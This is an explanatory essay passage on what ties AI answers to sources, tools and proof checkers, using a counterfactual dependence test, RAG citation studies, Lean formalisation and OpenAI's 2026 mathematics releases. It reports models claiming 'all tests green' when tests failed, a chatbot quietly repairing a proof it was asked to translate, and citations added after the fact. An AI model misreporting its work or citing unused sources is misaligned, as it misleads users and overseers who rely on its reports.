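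Even a perfect internal map would leave open what it refers to. A street plan with all the names removed might fit two towns equally well, and only its history would determine which town it shows. This is why Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think relations among representations are enough for meaning. Internal maps still matter a good deal for accuracy, because a model that has an internal map of where cities lie can sometimes answer a question that no sentence in its training text answers directly.

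### Images and outcomes

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of a paper by Coelho Mollo and Millière, concludes that models can refer to things without images or a body. To test whether a camera would connect a model to the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. Engineers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would have far richer information than a language model, including how objects look and move, but it would still be learning from records of other people's dealings with the world.

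Images would help a model answer some questions, such as what colour a building is. They would help much less with the questions models are known to invent answers to, which tend to be about facts a photograph doesn't show, such as Canberra being the capital of Australia.

Training on outcomes changes a model in a different way. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model's words gain no new connection to the world if developers simply attach it to a robot and have it pass on instructions. But some newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, the positions of the robot's own parts, and sequences of actions. Training keeps at least some of their internal states because those states help the robot succeed at a task. Dropping a cup counts as a failure however convincingly the robot describes it, so this training avoids the problem of raters who reward plausible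 answers. It rewards success only at the tasks in the training, though, and learning to move cups gives a robot no information about who proved a theorem.

### About the world, and wrong about it

If Mandelkern and Linzen are right that models' words refer, then DeepSeek-V3 produced a meaningful sentence about a real man when it gave 3 July as Kalai's birthday, even though it invented the date. The sentence has to be about Kalai to be false about him. Luke's message about Peano was false in the same way. So showing that a model's words have meaning doesn't show that its answer is trustworthy.

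A thermometer understands nothing, and nobody thinks it intends to refer to the air in the room, but a working thermometer shows 21 degrees because the room is at 21 degrees. When the room cools, the reading falls. A language model answering from memory has no such connection to the present temperature, even if the word "temperature" in its answer does refer to temperature. Software could provide that connection by copying the thermometer's reading into the model's input.

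## What ties an answer to sources, tools and checks

An answer is grounded in something to the degree that it would have been different if that thing had been different. For example, a chatbot with a thermometer's reading in its input will usually give a different temperature when the room cools. A chatbot without the reading might also print "21 degrees" and happen to be right, but its answer doesn't depend on the room's temperature. Opening a window to cool the room and then asking both again could show which is which.

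### Why dependence

This dependence test resembles Nozick's sensitivity condition, which requires that someone would not hold a belief if it were false. But here an answer can depend on a document, a program's output or a proof checker's verdict, as well as on the fact itself. The test also allows for degrees. If a researcher altered a document in 100 ways, a model's answers would be more strongly grounded in it if they followed 80 of the changes than if they followed only 20.

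An answer grounded in a source has to change in the right way when the source changes. Suppose a model reads a page that gives someone's birthday, and adding a stray comma to the page makes it print a different date. Its answer varies with the page but doesn't track the birthday on it. A grounded answer would change if the birthday on the page changed, but not if a comma were added.

Altering a document is also a better way to test whether a model used it than removing it. A student might copy a date from her textbook while sitting next to a friend who knows the date. Without the book, she would have asked the friend and written the same date, so taking the book away wouldn't show that she had used it. Changing the date in the book would show this, because her answer would change too.

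The dependence test rules out a lucky guess at Adam Kalai's birthday, because the model would have made the same guess whatever date was in the documents. A simpler standard, which counts an answer as grounded whenever some document supports it, would accept the guess as soon as someone found a page with the right date. However, anyone can apply the simpler standard to a single answer, whereas the dependence test requires running the system again under changed conditions.

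Passing the test doesn't make an answer true. Google's advice to put glue on pizza depended closely on a joke on Reddit, and if the joke had been about honey, the advice might well have been to use honey. But the joke didn't depend on how cheese behaves, so the advice didn't either. Calling an answer grounded is therefore not much use unless you also say what it is grounded in.

Arithmetic needs slightly different treatment, because 17 × 23 couldn't have been anything but 391. Instead, one can change the 23 to 24 and see whether the method gives 408, as it will if it really multiplies. With a proof, one can insert a mistake and see whether the checker catches it, because a pass from a checker that passes every proof is no evidence that the proof is correct.

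### One question asked four ways

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many days William Henry Harrison was president of the United States. He took office on 4 March 1841 and died on 4 April, so the right answer is 31.

If the chatbot answers from memory, the input contains only the question. The model may well print 31, since a lot of text mentions Harrison's short presidency. That answer depends on the training text and, through it, on what happened in 1841, but not on anything the user can point to.

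Now suppose the user pastes in a biography that gives both dates, and the model prints 31 again. It may have calculated the difference between the dates, or it may have produced 31 without using them. The user sees the same answer either way, and a citation to the biography would be correct in both cases.

Changing "4 April" to "14 April" in the biography separates these possibilities. If the model prints 41, it has used the page. If it prints 31 without comment, it has probably answered from memory. It might also print 31 and point out that the page gives the wrong date of death, which is the most useful reply for someone who wants to know about Harrison. That reply also depends on the page, because the model would not give the warning if the date were correct.

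However, someone checking the arithmetic in a novel about an alternative 1841 would want 41. Ariana Martino, a data scientist quoted in Communications of the ACM, similarly says that businesses need information to be true "in the particular context that they're working in". A model that always follows the page is easy to mislead, but there is no point in giving a page to a model that never follows it.

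Finally, the model can write a short program that subtracts one date from the other. A computer runs it and returns 31. The subtraction is as reliable as the computer, but the model still chose the dates and the formula. If the model took 14 April from the altered biography, the program returns 41. If it wrote a program that counts both the first and the last day, the program returns 32 without reporting an error.

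Developers connect models to outside sources and checks in several ways, which leave different openings for error.

| Method | What gets checked, and by what | Where the model can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: software pastes passages into the input | A search program compares the passages with the question | It can ignore or misread the passages |
| Citation: the model prints a reference beside a statement | Nothing, unless a person or another program compares the two | It can cite a passage that doesn't support the statement, or that had no effect on it |
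| Tool call: outside software carries out a request and returns text | The tool checks that it can process the request | It can request the wrong thing or misreport the result |
| Program run: a computer executes the model's code | The computer checks that the code runs, and any tests check particular results | It can solve the wrong problem or write weak tests |
| Proof checking: a program examines a formal proof | The checker tests whether every step follows | It can prove something different from what it wrote in ordinary language |

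### Retrieval and citation

In a typical retrieval system, software cuts a collection of documents into short passages. When a question arrives, a search program picks the passages that match it best, and the software adds them to the language model's input along with the question. The model then continues the text as usual. Because the search ranks passages by how well they match the question, a false passage on the right subject can rank highly.

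Citations tie an answer to its sources less closely than they seem to, because a model generates them like the rest of its text and can cite a passage it didn't use. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers using retrieved documents. The paper calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document was also among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement.

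Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model already has an answer and then finds a source to cite for it. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document gives Berlin as the capital, and another praises Berlin's night-life. A model that already had "Berlin" from its training might cite the first document merely because it agrees, or the second because it contains the word.

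Researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to give answers with sources, on 1,444 real questions that Wikipedia can answer. For each question, a search program found 30 Wikipedia passages, another program reordered them, and the top five went into the input. The researchers then took a phrase from the model's answer, usually two to four tokens long, added it to the end of a different document, and ran the questions again with the altered documents. A document that merely ends in "Emperor penguin" is no evidence about which penguin is the largest, so the model shouldn't cite it for that.

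The old statement reappeared in 63 to 70 per cent of the new answers. When the researchers planted the phrase in a random document, the model cited that document for it in 12 per cent of cases (116 of 936). The figure was 57 per cent for documents that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55 per cent for documents it had already cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues measured how often the model cited documents that they had tampered with, and found that a matching phrase can be enough for the model to cite a document. Their summary, that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness, goes further than the experiment, because the share of the model's ordinary citations that were unfaithful could be quite different. They also acknowledge that adding the phrase may have changed how the model arrived at its answer. The test covers one model from 2024, and newer systems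 may do better or worse.

Unlike the Harrison example, the experiment didn't alter the passages that the model had originally cited. Wallat and colleagues discuss that test too, but they point out that if someone changes a cited page, a model with a faithful citation might still give the old answer by switching to another document or to its memory. Its output would then look the same as if it had never used the page. Researchers would have to examine the network's internal activity to tell the two apart, or use invented facts that no other document contains.

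Some systems write the answer first and search for a source afterwards. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, which correctly describes how the answer arose. But a late search can still tie the answer to the source if the software withholds any statement for which it finds no support. Suppose a model answers "31 days" from memory, and the software then finds a biography with the two dates and lets the answer through. If the biography had given 14 April for one of those dates, the software would have blocked the answer. Whether the user receives "31 days" therefore depends on the biography, even though the biography played no part in producing the answer. If the software can't block answers, a late citation only gives the user a place to check.

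The software that compares answers with sources can also make mistakes. One common method, described in a review by Malin and colleagues, counts the words that two texts share. "Harrison died on 4 April 1841" and "Harrison died on 14 April 1841" match in five words out of six, even though the dates differ. Other methods compare the general meaning of sentences and can miss a false detail in a sentence on the right subject. Malin and colleagues find that ratings from another language model usually agree best with human ratings. However, that model could make the same mistake about the source as the model it is checking.

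Malin and colleagues also report that earlier studies linked retrieval with greater faithfulness, but it is harder to say how much retrieval reduces false answers. Communications of the ACM cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara, which gives each model a document to summarise. Popular models hallucinated between 2.5 and 8.5 per cent of the time, and some more than 15 per cent. The magazine also cites Stanford researchers who found rates of 69 to 88 per cent on legal questions that models answered without a document. The gap reflects not just the effect of the documents, because summarising a page is much easier than recalling a court case. Both sets of figures describe models from around 2024.

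Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in the same article, advises against using a model as a store of knowledge. He and his colleagues suggest treating it as a translator that converts supplied material from one form to another. For example, a lawyer could give it five judgments she has found herself and ask for a table of the holdings. The model could still garble a holding, but she could check it against the judgment, and the model would not need to supply any cases.

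### Tools and programs

A model calls a tool such as a calculator by writing a request in a fixed format, for example the tool's name followed by two dates. Outside software recognises the format, pauses generation and adds the tool's result, "31", to the text. If the tool had returned 41, a well-trained model would almost certainly have written 41, so the number in its answer depends heavily on the tool.

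The network reads a tool's result as text and can copy it wrongly, give it the wrong unit or leave it out. This problem often comes up in programming, where programmers usually check code with tests that run it on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Fowler complains that models will announce "all tests green", meaning that every test passed, but some fail when he runs them himself. He suggests that a junior engineer who did that would soon be in trouble with human resources.

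Fowler doesn't say how often this happens or whether the models had run the tests. Inventing a result without running the tests and misreporting a failure are different faults that need different remedies. In the cases he describes, though, the message fails the dependence test either way, because it appeared even though the tests failed. The tests were still a good check on the code, and developers can have the software show the test output directly so that users don't have to rely on the model's description.

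Even a program that passes its tests can be wrong. A test of the Harrison program might check only that the result is a positive number, and the program that returns 32 would pass. If the model writes both the program and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both.

### What a proof checker checks

Mathematics offers a much stricter check. In the programming language Lean, people can write a theorem and its proof so exactly that a computer can test whether every step follows from the ones before it. Persuasive writing doesn't affect the result. If a step is missing, the proof fails, unless its author has marked the gap with the keyword "sorry" or added an assumption as an extra axiom. Anyone relying on a Lean proof has to check for both.

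Most mathematicians write for other people, so a model usually produces an argument in ordinary mathematical prose and then translates it into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that the translation can pass while the original is wrong. They gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra this theorem:

if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

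The theorem is true, but the proof they supplied used the wrong factorisation, p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument as a Lean proof, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which the square can't be negative and neither can x + 1 when x is at least −1.

The chatbot had repaired the proof instead of translating it. That might please a student who only wanted the theorem, but it would mislead one who wanted to know whether her own argument worked. The dependence test correctly implies that the Lean check supports the theorem but not the prose proof. The check would have failed if the formal proof had contained a bad step, but it passed even though the prose proof was wrong.

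Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine, a group of 10,000 AI agents worked on it, and a Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result was right. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

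One step in OpenAI's paper controls the first m derivatives of a solution, which measure how smoothly it varies, by controlling m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it requires control of m + 5 derivatives, and its proof uses a different infinite sum. Elsewhere, the code's bound and the argument for it both differ from the paper's.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean code provides a check on the theorem, but the paper that people would read to understand the theorem still needs ordinary review.

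Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general method can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than problems that computers provably can't solve. Like the theorems about inevitable hallucination, this result covers all possible texts and doesn't give a failure rate for actual ones. People can still compare a particular Lean statement with the claim in the paper. They need to do at least that, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

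### The 722 manuscripts

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried AI models on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the models confidently produced proofs of all ten, of which expert reviewers judged two correct. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same problems and came to believe that at least six of its attempts were probably correct, though mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says it is hard to establish whether proofs of such problems are correct without expert review.

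Models improved quickly after that. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that every result came with a Lean proof that a machine can recheck. OpenAI's next large release included both checked and unchecked work.

That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. Each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

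A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

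Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts in Lean, about 42 per cent. Lean is very good at catching a wrong sign, because the next line no longer follows. The model might correct the sign while translating, as it corrected the factorisation, and leave the mistake in the prose. But if the proof depended on that sign, Lean would reject a formal version that kept the mistake.

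The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the release, but that counts only the problems people found in the first days, and the true error rate is probably higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries about the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. Seven struck him as relevant and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

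A manuscript can be correct, and more than a guess, without a Lean proof. The same model produced the manuscripts with and without Lean proofs, apparently with the same general skill, and a careful expert could later confirm an unchecked proof as written. Until then, the reader has to go by the model's record on similar problems. For a checked result, she can rely on the Lean check, which would have failed if the formal proof had been bad.

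Another model's opinion is a poor replacement for a check. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release. The model described at least one of the prominent results as "a serious hallucination". It may be right, but unless it names a faulty step that someone can examine, its verdict is another unverified answer, as praise for the proof would have been.

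### Whether an outside check counts

Defenders of the universal claim can accept all of this and reply that the model still generates every word, including the Lean proof, while other software does the checking. On this view, every proof the model writes is a hallucination, and Lean only identifies which ones are valid.

The reply is right about the network, which doesn't change when someone connects it to Lean. Without the tools, the same network would be a less reliable product. Karpathy similarly distinguished assistants from the bare models inside them. But a person who asks an assistant for a proof or a date gets the answer from the whole system, so she needs to assess the whole system.

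A pharmacist who looks up a dose in a reference book and tells it to a customer hasn't made it up, because if the book had given 5 milligrams instead of 10, she would have said 5. This is true even though her brain produces every word, just as it does when she answers from memory. The book isn't part of her, and closing it would leave her with the memory she had before. It also can't prevent her from misreading a line.

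The pharmacist would lose that defence if she glanced at the page and gave the dose she already had in mind, and so would a model that cites a document it hasn't used. The dependence test also doesn't measure the ability to recognise an unsuitable source. The pharmacist would probably notice if she had picked up a veterinary dosing guide by mistake. A system connected to sources needs similar judgement, or a person to choose suitable documents for it.

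It seems reasonable to count a check as the system's own if a failure changes what the user receives without her having to act. Software that withholds every proof Lean rejects meets this condition. A user who copies a chatbot's code to her computer and runs it has made the check herself, and the chatbot's answer was unverified until then. Fowler's models don't meet the condition either, because he received a message that the tests had passed when they had failed.

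The collection of 722 manuscripts as a whole doesn't meet the condition either, since OpenAI published some with Lean proofs and some without. A reader has to look up whether a particular manuscript has one.

The objection that the model generates every word is strongest when the model writes the final sentence after a tool returns its result, because it can still miscopy 31 as 13. For some answers, developers can prevent this by having the software print the result directly on the screen, so that the model doesn't generate the number.
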